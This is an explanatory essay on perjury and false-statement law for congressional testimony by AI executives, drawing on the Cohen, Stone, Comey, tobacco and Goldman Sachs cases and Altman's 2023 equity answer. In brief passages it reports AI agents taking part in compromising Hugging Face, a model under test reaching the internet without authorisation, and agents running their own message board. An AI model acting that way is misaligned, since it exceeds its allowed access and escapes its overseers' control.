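Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to two congressional committees. He had told them in writing that a plan for a Trump tower in Moscow ended in January 2016, but he had worked on it until about June. The judge gave him two months for this, to run alongside three years for other crimes. Roger Stone, a political consultant and Trump ally, told a House committee that he had never exchanged emails or texts with the man he called his go-between to WikiLeaks. According to the indictment, the two men exchanged more than thirty text messages on the day he testified. A jury convicted Stone in 2019 of obstruction, false statements and witness tampering,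 and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Trump commuted the sentence before Stone reported to prison and later pardoned him.

Cohen and Stone each made a specific denial that their own messages disproved, while the Clemens jury had to decide whose memory to trust. Neither Cohen's case nor Stone's began with a committee noticing a lie, because both came from Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, who already had their messages.

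James Comey's case is still unresolved. In September 2025, five days before the five-year time limit expired, prosecutors charged Comey, whom Trump had dismissed as director of the FBI, with making a false statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee and obstructing it. The charge concerned his 2020 answer to Senator Ted Cruz that he stood by earlier testimony, in which he had denied authorising anyone at the FBI to act as an anonymous source. In one question, Cruz had summarised two old answers, brought in the conflicting account of Comey's former deputy and asked who was telling the truth. Comey's lawyers argued that no one could base a charge on a reply to that. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 without deciding this point, because she found that the prosecutor who had obtained the indictment held her post unlawfully.

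The Justice Department appealed the dismissal of its case against Comey, one of Trump's longtime adversaries (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*). At the argument on 15 September 2026, two of the three judges appeared to agree that the improper appointment meant the case could not proceed, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. If the dismissal stands, the time limit may well prevent a new charge. By early November a magistrate judge in Washington had dismissed another prosecution, of two former senior FBI officials accused of lying to Congress about investigations into Hunter Biden, according to Law360's *False Statements Case Against Ex-FBI Officials Tossed*.

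A committee's referral to the Justice Department is only a letter with evidence attached, and no law obliges a prosecutor to act on it or even reply. In October 2024 a Republican-led House panel referred Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York, over his testimony about deaths in nursing homes during the pandemic. The department took no visible action under President Biden. In April 2025, after Trump had taken office and the department's leadership had changed, the House Oversight Committee's chairman sent the referral again with largely the same evidence. Within weeks, news organisations were reporting a criminal investigation.

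Until January 2029, any referral of an AI executive will go to Trump's appointees. Whether a false answer leads to a charge may therefore depend partly on the company's relationship with the White House, and that possibility will make any prosecution less credible.

### Altman's answer about equity

A prosecutor who wanted to pursue Altman over his 2023 answer about equity would begin with the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what rules they would write for AI, and Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer them, and Altman said he loved his current job. "You make a lot of money, do you?" Kennedy asked. "No," Altman said. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy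 said "Really?" and Altman said yes. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, then ended his questions.

The oath and the tribunal are easy to establish. The transcript records that the witnesses took the oath before Altman's opening statement. It lists the senators who attended but doesn't show who was in the room for each answer. However, the chairman had just given Kennedy the floor and called on the next senator immediately afterwards, so at least two senators were present, and the committee's rules require only one.

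The case fails on falsity. Altman confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake. His explanation depends on the routine legal distinction between owning part of a fund and owning the shares that the fund holds. On that reading, "I have no equity in OpenAI" was true as worded, and Bronston protects him. An ordinary listener might well have taken the sentence to mean that he would gain nothing if OpenAI grew more valuable, but Kennedy did not ask whether he would.

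A prosecutor would also need to prove that Altman did not believe what he said. In 2023, OpenAI's web page about its structure said that Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment before he joined full-time. Publishing this suggests that he was not trying to hide it. The statement would help him less if it appeared only after the hearing, so a careful investigator would check the date. Altman's lawyers have dismissed the whole line of questioning at the trial as "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", in a filing quoted by Tech Brew.

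The statement was probably material, even though Kennedy's question sounds like banter. Altman was asking Congress to license his own industry, and a witness who appears to have no money at stake is more persuasive. The defence would argue that no senator's view of licensing depended on a small holding in an old fund.

The two-witness rule would hardly matter, since Altman has admitted the interest and the fund will have records. The other statutes do not improve the case. Section 1623 does not cover Senate testimony, so a prosecutor could not prove a lie simply by contrasting his Senate answer with his courtroom one. Section 1001 covers concealment, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose, and Altman had volunteered the remark. An obstruction charge would require proof of an improper purpose, and there is no public evidence of one.

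Altman's opening "No" was arguably more misleading than his sentence about equity. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that he had amassed $4 billion, mostly outside OpenAI. But "a lot of money" has no fixed meaning, and he could say he thought Kennedy was asking about his pay.

A prosecution on this evidence would almost certainly fail. The general limit for federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors would also have to charge Altman over the answer by the middle of May 2028, eight months before the next president takes office. In 2023, he could have been asked, "Do you have any financial interest in OpenAI, directly or through a fund, a company or a relative?" A knowingly false "no" would have been perjury, and prosecutors could have used the fund's records to prove it.

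### Why statements about AI are hard to prove false

Altman's answer concerned something with an owner and records, but most of what lawmakers want to know about AI is harder to establish, often because the important word has no agreed meaning. Owen Lattimore, a scholar of Asia whom senators accused of advancing Soviet interests, told a Senate subcommittee in 1952 that he was not a Communist "sympathizer". Prosecutors charged him with perjury, but the courts threw out that count because the word was too vague for anyone to know what he had denied. The government eventually dropped the whole case.

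"Safe" is at least as vague as "sympathizer". At the 2023 hearing, Altman told Senator Chris Coons that a model "needs to meet a bar of safety" before release, but did not say what that bar was. "Deploy" is also ambiguous. An executive might say the company has not deployed a model, meaning customers cannot use it, while thousands of the company's own agents run on it every day.

Numbers in testimony help less than they seem to in proving an answer false. In his written testimony, which Digital Watch reproduced, Altman said that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time, and was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to them. But a refusal rate depends on which requests the testers chose, and blunt requests give a much higher rate than requests written by people trying to get round the safeguards. Disproving the 99% figure would require OpenAI's test set and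 its results. Altman also wrote that the company maintains "strict internal security controls", which no test results could disprove.

The perjury statute punishes a witness for stating what he does not believe, so even a forecast or opinion can in principle be perjury. A chief executive could commit it by swearing that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks when he thinks otherwise. But the prosecutor would have to prove what he privately thought, which usually means finding a message in which he said the opposite. Prosecutors never charged the tobacco executives who testified in 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

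Knowledge inside an AI company is also unusually scattered. One team runs the dangerous-capability tests, another watches the logs, and the chief executive may see a summary of both a week later, so he can honestly give a badly wrong answer. Companies can face charges for false statements by their staff, but courts disagree about whether a prosecutor may add together what several employees knew when none of them knew the whole. AI agents make this worse. An executive who swore in early July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had no message board of their own would have been wrong, and data on the company's servers could have proved it, but he might not have known.

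Prosecutors can sometimes prove that a witness who said "I don't recall" did remember. The closest example is the case of Lewis "Scooter" Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, who blamed a poor memory for false accounts he had given about a CIA officer whose identity had leaked. Witnesses described conversations he had had about her in the weeks before he claimed to have learned of her job from a journalist. A jury convicted him in 2007 of perjury, obstruction and making a false statement. The case took a special prosecutor, many months and testimony from a series of officials who remembered the conversations.

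### Writing better questions

A broad question about character or policy lets the witness answer with a belief. Molo asked many such questions when he cross-examined Altman. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I believe I’m a truthful person", according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). When pressed, he conceded that there must have been some time in his life when he had not. This questioning may have worked on the jury, which had to decide whether to trust him, but it would be useless in a perjury case. The wording is also uncertain without the official record. When Molo asked if he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so" according to The Ringer and Bloomberg, but "I think so" according to The Mendocino Voice.

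Senator Lindsey Graham did better at the 2023 hearing with shorter questions. He asked Altman whether AI could create a situation in which a drone selected its own target. Altman said, "I think we shouldn't allow that." Graham noticed the evasion and asked again, as the Court in Bronston said a questioner should. "Well, can it be done?" he said, and Altman answered, "Sure."

A question about a company's conduct is useful if an email could prove the answer wrong. Such a question usually names a model, a date, a document and a decision.

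Coons raised what he called the fundamental question, how OpenAI decides that a model is "safe enough to deploy", but then moved on to training methods. Altman answered with the reasons for releasing models at all, until Coons interrupted to say that he had two and a half minutes left. Coons could have asked, "Before you approved the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, did anyone at OpenAI recommend in writing that you delay it?" If Altman said yes, the committee could ask for the document. If he said no, a single message could prove his answer false.

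A member of Congress investigating the Hugging Face breach might ask whether OpenAI took the warning signs seriously, and any executive would say that it did. It would be better to ask about a particular security alert: "When did you first see the 27 June alert, or any report of it, and did you or anyone else then decide to continue testing GPT-5.6 Sol?" If an executive said that he first heard of it in late July, an earlier message about it in his inbox would be evidence that his answer was false.

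"Did you rush the launch?" is another question with only one likely answer. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date of 13 May, and the company replied that it had not cut corners. A committee could instead ask, "On what date did you receive the written results of the dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4o, and had you already decided to launch on 13 May 2024?" The dates of the results and the decision would show whether the answer was true, without anyone having to agree on what counts as rushing.

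When a witness gives an opinion, the questioner has to ask about the facts behind it. If a chief executive says he believes that a model poses little risk, the next questions are who told him so, what he read, and whether anyone at the company gave him a higher written estimate. He can honestly hold any opinion about the risk, but whether he received the estimate is a question of fact. Each of these should be a separate question. Cruz's question to Comey shows the problem with combining several into one.

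The weakness of narrow questions is that the questioner has to know enough to ask them. A witness can truthfully answer a question about the 27 June alert without mentioning one on 20 June. Good examiners therefore start with open questions to find out what there is, then narrow them. They also get the documents first. The Senate's Backpage investigators had company records before they called its chief executive, while Kennedy seems to have asked his question casually.

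Five minutes is rarely enough to ask an open question, hear the answer and rule out the witness's possible excuses. House rules let a committee give staff lawyers or selected members up to an hour in total to question a witness, split equally between the two parties, and a deposition allows much longer. Members can also send written questions after a hearing, as four senators, including Kennedy, did with Altman in 2023. Companies' lawyers usually draft the replies, which tend to be accurate and dull. Witnesses do not normally swear to the replies, but the false-statement offence still applies because they go to a committee.

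### Making the company answer

A precise question still fails if the witness honestly does not know the answer. In federal civil lawsuits, Rule 30(b)(6) addresses this by requiring a company to prepare someone to testify on its behalf to whatever is "known or reasonably available" to the company. Preparation means reading files, asking colleagues and, in an AI company, probably searching logs that nobody has looked at before. Since 2020, both sides have also had to discuss the topics beforehand.

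"I don't know" is therefore a much worse answer from a company's representative than it would be from Altman or Huang. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in Resolution Trust Corporation v. Southern Union (1993) that sending someone who knows nothing about the listed topics amounts to not turning up, and the judge can penalise the company accordingly. Some courts also stop a company from presenting facts at trial that its representative claimed not to know.

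A topic for OpenAI might read: "Every occasion between 1 May and 31 July 2026 on which a model under test reached the internet without authorisation, when staff learned of each, and who decided whether testing should continue." If Altman were asked this himself, he could truthfully say that he does not have the list. The company would have to compile one or explain to a judge why it could not.

This method rarely gives prosecutors anyone to charge, because a representative who unknowingly repeats a colleague's lie does not commit perjury. The company can usually correct or contradict the testimony later, though it has to explain the change to a judge or jury. Lawyers also prepare representatives heavily, so their answers can sound scripted. A plaintiff who needs to know what Altman himself knew or intended has to question Altman.

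Congress has no equivalent rule. A committee can still name its topics in advance, ask for whoever runs the tests, and write both into the terms when it negotiates over a subpoena. The House Oversight Committee's letter in May came close to this by asking to hear from the officer in charge of conflict reviews rather than from Altman.

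## How testimony is carried into later cases, with tobacco as the example

In May 2026, Molo confronted Altman with an answer about equity that Altman had given the Senate in an earlier year. The hearsay rule generally stops lawyers from proving a fact by quoting what somebody said outside the courtroom, because the jury did not see the speaker and the other side could not cross-examine them. But there are exceptions for most of what an executive is likely to have said, and the most useful one does not require the statement to have been made under oath.

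Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party to a lawsuit cannot keep out its own past statements by calling them hearsay. For a company, these include what its authorised spokespeople said, and what any employee said about matters within their job while employed there. A plaintiff suing OpenAI could therefore use Altman's Senate testimony, the company's blog post about the Hugging Face breach and an engineer's chat message. The rule applies only when a statement is used against the party that made it, so OpenAI could not use the rule to introduce Altman's testimony in its own defence.

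The hearsay rule applies only to statements that a lawyer offers as true, so a plaintiff who quotes an executive's false denial to show that the company deceived people does not need an exception to the rule.

The oath matters more for witnesses who no longer work for the company. Suppose a former safety researcher says that managers ignored a warning, then testifies at trial that they did not. If the researcher made the first statement under oath at a deposition, hearing or earlier trial, Rule 801(d)(1) lets jurors treat it as evidence that the managers ignored the warning. If the researcher made it to a journalist, jurors have traditionally been allowed to use it only as a reason to doubt the researcher's testimony. In 2024 the federal courts' rule-makers proposed dropping this distinction, and on their usual timetable the change would take effect in December 2026.

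If a witness has died, refuses to testify or lives beyond the court's reach, Rule 804(b)(1) admits their earlier testimony, but only against a party that had the chance to question them at the time and a similar reason to do so. In a civil case, it is enough that a predecessor with the same interest had that chance. Congressional testimony usually fails this test. When Chris Painter of METR told senators about the roughly 700 agents that took part in compromising Hugging Face, OpenAI's lawyers could not question him. If he were unavailable later, a plaintiff probably could not read his account to a jury to prove what the agents did.

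Depositions are easier to reuse. Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets an opponent use the deposition of a company's officer, or of the representative it sent under Rule 30(b)(6), for any purpose, even if that person could testify in court. A deposition from an earlier lawsuit qualifies if the new lawsuit concerns the same subject and the same parties or their successors. A new plaintiff has to rely on the rules of evidence instead, under which an officer's deposition is normally admissible as the company's own statement.

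### Suing over a false statement

American courts almost never let one person sue another for damages over perjury alone, even when the false statement can be quoted. Perjury is an offence against the state, and if courts allowed such suits, the losing side in any trial could start a second one against the witnesses. Maine is a rare exception, with a statute that lets someone who lost a case through perjury sue.

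Witnesses in court also cannot be sued for damages over their testimony. In Briscoe v. LaHue (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let convicted defendants sue police officers who they said had lied at their trials. It reasoned that witnesses who feared lawsuits might stay away or slant their testimony, and that the threat of prosecution was enough to deter lies. If Altman had lied to the jury in Oakland, Musk could not have sued him for the lie.

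Witnesses before Congress have less protection. Tobacco companies argued that they could not be liable for what their chief executives had told a House subcommittee, even if it was false. Judge Gladys Kessler (2004), in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, rejected that argument because the government was alleging fraud, and she held that the common-law immunity of legislative witnesses covers only defamation.

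The companies had more success with the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s. It is based on the First Amendment right to petition the government and protects people from liability for trying to persuade officials to act, even when their motive is to hurt competitors. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co., Inc. v. Philip Morris Inc* (2001), the Third Circuit extended it to the cigarette manufacturers' settlement with the states. A wholesaler claimed that the settlement had allowed the manufacturers to operate as a cartel, and the court held that they were immune from the antitrust claim.

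Courts deny this protection to a sham, such as a company's objections to a rival's licence made only to cause delay. They are less consistent about whether it covers lies. Timothy Muris wrote for the FTC in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2004) that the doctrine did not protect deliberate misrepresentations a company had allegedly used to win monopoly power. But in 2024 the Third Circuit applied the doctrine to antitrust claims over what the drug maker Merck had told regulators about its mumps vaccine. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which favours stronger competition law, asked the Supreme Court to clarify whether fraudulent misrepresentations are immune.

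This matters for AI because executives who testify before Congress are often lobbying it. Altman made his sworn claim about GPT-4's six months of testing in the same appearance where he asked for a licensing agency. If the claim had been a lie, anyone suing over it would have faced a Noerr-Pennington defence. That defence would be much weaker in a suit over the nearly identical claim in the company's launch announcement, so the unsworn version may well be the better basis for a fraud case.

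The doctrine doesn't necessarily keep the testimony from the jury. In Pennington, the Supreme Court said a judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps show the purpose and character of other conduct. A plaintiff could claim that the launch statement was the fraud and use the testimony to show what the company was trying to achieve.

### Testimony that outsiders cannot read

A lawyer also has to know that the testimony exists. Most depositions never become public, because parties exchange them privately before trial, often under a court order that forbids disclosure. If the case settles, the transcript may stay in a law firm's files for good. In Seattle Times v. Rhinehart (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned in pretrial discovery as a party to a lawsuit. A plaintiff in a related case can ask the first court to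 relax its order, and some appeals courts encourage judges to agree, to avoid repeating the same questioning.

Testimony to the FTC under a civil investigative demand is harder to get. It is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agency can share it with other law enforcers who promise to keep it confidential, but an ordinary plaintiff usually has to wait until the FTC uses it in a case. Even if Anthropic's executives have already testified to the FTC, a customer suing the company would probably have to question them from the beginning.

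### Seven chief executives

The tobacco companies' testimony to Congress was public from the start. On 14 April 1994, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on health, swore in the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies. They had come to deny a suggestion made to the same subcommittee three weeks earlier by David Kessler (no relation to the judge), the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that manufacturers might be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted.

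Some of their denials were flat statements of fact. The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* records William Campbell of Philip Morris, the largest company, telling members that the company did not "manipulate nor independently control the level of nicotine in our products". He also told them that "cigarette smoking is not addictive". James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said that his company did nothing to hook smokers or keep them hooked.

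Later, in the exchange that became famous, Representative Ron Wyden asked each man in turn whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Campbell said, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." Johnston replied that cigarettes did not meet the classic definitions of addiction, and the other five gave similar answers about what they believed.

Accounts of the hearing often leave out the word "believe". The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking* has each executive testifying that "nicotine is not addictive", and *Testimony of the 7 CEOs of Big Tobacco*, on the website of the industry insider Jeffrey Wigand, uses the same phrase. Leaving the word out misleads readers about the legal position.

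Waxman wanted the chief executives themselves to answer. When Andrew Tisch of Lorillard tried to give his remaining time to Alexander Spears, the executive responsible for the company's research, Waxman refused. "This is our chance to hear from you," he said, according to the transcript on PBS. The exchange made good television, but Spears probably knew far more than Tisch about how Lorillard made its cigarettes.

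Campbell's testimony did lead to one quick result. He denied that Philip Morris had suppressed research by one of its scientists, Victor DeNoble, on whether rats would give themselves nicotine. DeNoble could not respond because he had signed a secrecy agreement. At Waxman's request, the company released him and a colleague, and two weeks later DeNoble told the subcommittee that Philip Morris had made him withdraw a paper and had closed his laboratory.

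### The insiders and the documents

Over several years before the hearing, Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Louisville law firm, had secretly copied documents belonging to the firm's client Brown & Williamson, another of the seven companies. *The New York Times* began to report on them on 7 May 1994, 23 days after the executives testified, and the University of California, San Francisco put them online in July 1995. In one, a 1963 memorandum, the company's general counsel wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". At the 1994 hearing, Thomas Sandefur, the company's chief executive, told Wyden that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

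Brown & Williamson went to court to recover the papers, which it said Williams had stolen and which it considered confidential legal advice. It subpoenaed Waxman and Wyden. A federal judge in Washington cancelled the subpoenas, and an appeals court agreed in 1995, because the Constitution protects material that members of Congress hold for their legislative work. That protection normally hinders companies fighting a congressional inquiry, and it also kept Brown & Williamson from getting its documents back.

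Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993, could describe what executives had said in private. On 29 November 1995 he gave a deposition in Mississippi, which was suing the industry over the cost of treating sick smokers. He testified that Sandefur had spoken of nicotine as addictive. A Kentucky judge had ordered Wigand not to reveal the company's secrets, and the transcript became public only when *The Wall Street Journal* published it in January 1996.

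The rules of evidence favoured the state here. Sandefur's alleged remark counted as the company's own statement, although Wigand's testimony did not because he no longer worked there. Brown & Williamson's lawyers had attended the deposition and had the chance to question Wigand, so his answers might have been usable even if he had later died or refused to testify. He also testified at the federal government's trial, more than nine years after the deposition.

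Lawsuits soon produced far more documents than the leaks had. Liggett, the smallest of the cigarette makers at the hearing, broke with the others in 1997 by admitting that smoking was addictive and caused cancer and by handing over internal documents. Minnesota obtained about 35 million pages from the industry for its lawsuit, which went to trial in January 1998. That spring the House Commerce Committee published some 39,000 documents that its chairman, Thomas Bliley, had subpoenaed. Bliley represented Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had a large factory, and had defended the industry in 1994.

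### The perjury inquiry and the settlements

In December 1994 Representative Martin Meehan sent the Justice Department a long memorandum arguing that the seven executives had committed perjury and other crimes. Prosecutors investigated the industry for more than four years but charged none of the seven. The inquiry's only conviction was of a small biotechnology company, which pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over exporting seeds for a high-nicotine tobacco it had developed with Brown & Williamson.

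The answers about belief were hard to prosecute, but the flat denials about controlling nicotine would have been easier. Under the five-year time limit, prosecutors had until April 1999 to charge anyone over those denials. Judge Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had falsely denied manipulating nicotine, but that was more than seven years after the deadline and in a civil case, which did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

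The states did not need to prove perjury. Mississippi argued that it had paid to treat smokers whom the industry had knowingly harmed and misled, and other states made similar arguments. Four states settled separately for about $40 billion in total. On 23 November 1998 the main manufacturers agreed to pay the other 46 about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They also accepted limits on advertising and agreed to put the documents from the lawsuits online.

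| Date | Event | Time since the hearing | Money or other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 1994 | Mississippi sues the industry | 5 weeks | Settled in 1997 for about $3.4 billion |
| 23 November 1998 | Settlement with 46 states | 4 years 7 months | About $206 billion over 25 years |
| 22 September 1999 | Justice Department files a civil racketeering suit | 5 years 5 months | No perjury charges; the time limit had passed in April |
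| 17 August 2006 | Judge Kessler finds the companies liable | 12 years 4 months | Court orders, but no damages |
| 22 May 2009 | Appeals court upholds most of the judgment | 15 years 1 month | Still no damages |
| 26 November 2017 | Corrective statements begin | 23 years 7 months | Advertising at the companies' expense |

### The racketeering case

The Justice Department sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law that Congress wrote mainly with organised crime in mind. It can apply to any group that carries out a pattern of certain crimes, including fraud by post or broadcast, and a pattern requires at least two acts. The government alleged that the companies had conspired since the 1950s to deceive smokers. It listed 148 racketeering acts, counting the appearances of five of the 1994 chief executives as one act each.

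In 2003 the companies asked Judge Kessler to throw out the allegations about nicotine before trial. They argued that the executives had only given opinions, that their testimony was protected speech, and that witnesses before Congress were immune. The government said the companies had used the televised hearing to mislead the public as well as Congress. Kessler refused the companies' request in July 2004, holding that a trial would have to settle whether the executives had been lobbying and what they had known.

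Judge Kessler heard the nine-month trial without a jury. The evidence included live testimony from 84 witnesses, written testimony from 162 and almost 14,000 exhibits. Before the trial, she had penalized Philip Morris for losing some of its evidence. According to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, she found that eleven senior people at the company had violated her order to preserve documents. She fined the company $250,000 for each of them, $2.75 million in all, and barred them from testifying.

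Her 2006 judgment found that the companies had defrauded smokers for decades. It also removed six acts from the list because of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on appeal, notes that all six were testimony to Congress. The five appearances from 1994 appear to account for most of them. The appeals court held that the doctrine does not protect deliberate falsehoods, which suggests that she may have been too generous to the companies. But the court did not decide whether she was right to exclude the testimony, because she had listed 108 other acts. The companies' own admissions and agreed facts had established 79 of those.

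So the seven answers to Wyden, the most famous sworn statements in the industry's history, were not among the acts that made the companies liable. The acts that did were mostly unsworn, such as press releases, advertisements and letters between lawyers about paying for favourable research. The appeals court did not quote the seven answers in its discussion of addiction, though it did quote sworn testimony from 1997 in which the head of Philip Morris said he liked Gummi Bears but was not addicted to them. It also quoted a 1994 television interview and a 1982 press release summarising testimony that compared the attachment to cigarettes with a fondness for tennis or hamburgers.

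Most of the proof that the public statements were lies came from internal documents. The judges relied on the 1963 memorandum that Williams had copied, and on the line "We are basically in the nicotine business" in a 1991 Reynolds report. In another document, a public relations executive warned the head of the industry's trade body that its basic position could lead to a finding that it was making false statements to sell cigarettes. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that executives there widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in 2010 when the companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, described more than 4,000 findings resting largely on internal documents and the testimony of former employees.

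The appeals court also explained how to prove what a company knew when that knowledge is spread among many people. It doubted that a court could establish an intent to deceive by adding up what different employees knew. But if a company's research consistently supports one conclusion, its staff accept that conclusion in internal memoranda, and its chief executive then publicly denies it, a judge may infer that the chief executive knew, even without proof that a particular memorandum reached them. Reckless disregard for the truth was also enough. In a case against an AI company, repeated safety findings that circulate among senior staff could therefore be valuable evidence, even without an email to the chief executive.

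The companies also argued that they had used an older, narrower definition of addiction, and that some of their statements were literally true. Literal truth can defeat a perjury charge, but the court held that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker means to mislead. It rejected the argument about definitions because the companies had used the narrow meaning to hide how hard it was to stop smoking.

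None of this produced a large payment. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but the appeals court ruled during the trial, in 2005, that the law's civil remedies could be used only to prevent future violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* contrasted the judge's withering findings with the minor sanctions she imposed. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", ordered the companies to stop making deceptive claims about cigarettes and required them to publish corrections. A government suit against an AI company under the same law would face the same limit, at least in Washington, D.C.

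The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, and the companies then fought for years over the wording of the corrections. One version would have required them to announce that they had "deliberately deceived the American public". In 2015 the appeals court rejected that language, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Philip Morris USA* called the ruling a victory. The foundation, which generally supports business interests, had argued that the law does not require companies to call themselves liars.

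The corrections finally began appearing in newspapers and on television on 26 November 2017. They stated that nicotine is the addictive drug in tobacco and that the companies had designed cigarettes to make them more addictive. The campaign ran for about a year, and signs went up in shops from 2023.

### Did the hearing bring the industry down?

Many people remember the hearing as the moment when the industry's defences collapsed, and the order of events seems to support them. In the four decades before 1994, the companies had faced hundreds of lawsuits without paying any damages. Within five years of the hearing, they had agreed to pay the states about $246 billion. The picture of seven men with their right hands raised also became, for jurors and voters, a simple image of an industry that could not be trusted.

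But pressure on the tobacco companies was building before the executives took the oath. Plaintiffs' lawyers had filed a huge class action over nicotine addiction in New Orleans on 29 March. A Mississippi lawyer had proposed suing for the state's medical costs in 1993. David Kessler had announced the FDA's interest in nicotine in February, and Williams had already copied his documents. Mississippi would probably have sued that spring even if Waxman had cancelled the hearing.

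The hearing made some difference. It got DeNoble released from his secrecy agreement, and Wigand later said that watching Sandefur testify on television had angered him. It also committed the companies to positions they could not easily abandon, and the documents made those positions look worse every month. If the executives had said only that smoking was hard to give up, the documents would still have been damaging, but they would have contradicted less of the testimony.

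Waxman could not pursue the investigation for long, because Republicans won the House that November and Bliley, who took over the full committee in January 1995, showed no wish to continue it. The FDA issued rules on tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the authority. Congress gave it that authority in 2009, 15 years after the hearing.

The seven executives who testified did not lose in court, but *Tobacco Under Oath*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, pointed out that none was still a chief executive by early 1998. Their testimony does not explain every departure, since Sandefur had died and a rival had bought American Tobacco. When their successors appeared before the Commerce Committee that January, they conceded, with qualifications, that nicotine was addictive under common definitions. By then the leaked documents and Liggett's admission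 had made a flat denial almost impossible.

The industry also survived. The manufacturers covered much of the cost of the 1998 settlement by raising prices, beginning with an increase of 45 cents a pack the same week. Higher prices helped reduce smoking, which fell from about a quarter of American adults in 1994 to about one in nine by 2023. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, still made a profit of more than $8 billion in 2023.

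## Four later cases: Goldman Sachs, Theranos, Meta and Apple

The tobacco litigation reached a judgment more than twelve years after the chief executives' hearing. Since then, executives of Goldman Sachs, Theranos, Meta and Apple have testified under oath about matters that their companies' own files also covered. None of them appears to have been charged with perjury for that testimony. All four cases led to penalties under other laws, usually much sooner than in tobacco.

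### Goldman Sachs

On 27 April 2010 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned seven current and former employees of the investment bank Goldman Sachs under oath. Goldman had sold securities built from risky mortgages shortly before the housing market collapsed. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, wanted to know whether the bank had bet on a collapse while selling them. Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive, testified that Goldman did not have "a massive short against the housing market" (a short is a bet that prices will fall) and "certainly did not bet against our clients".

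Levin already had the bank's emails. In one, from November 2007, Blankfein had told colleagues that Goldman "lost money, then made more than we lost because of shorts". In another, an executive called a security "one shitty deal", and the bank went on selling it. Levin repeated the phrase many times that day. When he asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt about such messages, Viniar called them "very unfortunate to have on e-mail", and people in the room laughed.

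The subcommittee calculated in its April 2011 report that Goldman's net bet against mortgages had peaked at $13.9 billion in June 2007. In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senator Levin Statement on DOJ Announcement on Goldman Sachs*, Levin said the bank had told investors its interests were "aligned" with theirs while betting heavily against the securities it was selling them. He also told reporters Goldman had "misled Congress", according to the Hartford Business Journal's *No ‘viable basis’ to prosecute Goldman, Justice Department says*.

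Levin sent the Justice Department a formal referral the same month. On 9 August 2012 the department said there was "not a viable basis" for a criminal prosecution (ABC News, *DOJ Will Not Prosecute Goldman Sachs in Financial Crisis Probe*, 2012). The department left open the possibility of reconsidering if new evidence emerged (Yost, *Government won’t seek fraud charges against Goldman Sachs*, 2012). Goldman said it was pleased that the matter was over.

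The department did not publish its reasoning on Blankfein's testimony, but the case had clear difficulties. "Massive" is about as vague as "sympathizer", the word that defeated the case against Owen Lattimore. Blankfein had also told the senators that Goldman lost a total of about $1.2 billion on residential mortgages over 2007 and 2008, an odd result for a bank with a huge winning bet. A firm that trades securities for a living routinely takes the other side of its clients' trades, so he could say that this was not betting against them.

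The penalties came from a lawsuit by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. It had sued Goldman on 16 April 2010, eleven days before the hearing, over a security called Abacus. The SEC alleged that the bank had not told buyers that a hedge fund, Paulson & Co., had helped choose the mortgages and was betting that they would fail. Goldman settled that July for $550 million and acknowledged that its marketing materials had been incomplete. Fabrice Tourre, the young trader who had worked on the deal, had denied the allegations to Levin's panel. In 2013 a jury found him liable for fraud, and a judge later ordered him to pay more than $825,000.

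The hearing cannot have caused the lawsuit, which came first, although the publicity may have made Goldman keener to settle. The SEC did not pursue everything Levin complained of. On the day the Justice Department declined to prosecute, Goldman disclosed that SEC staff had also closed an inquiry into another of its mortgage offerings without recommending action, according to DS News.

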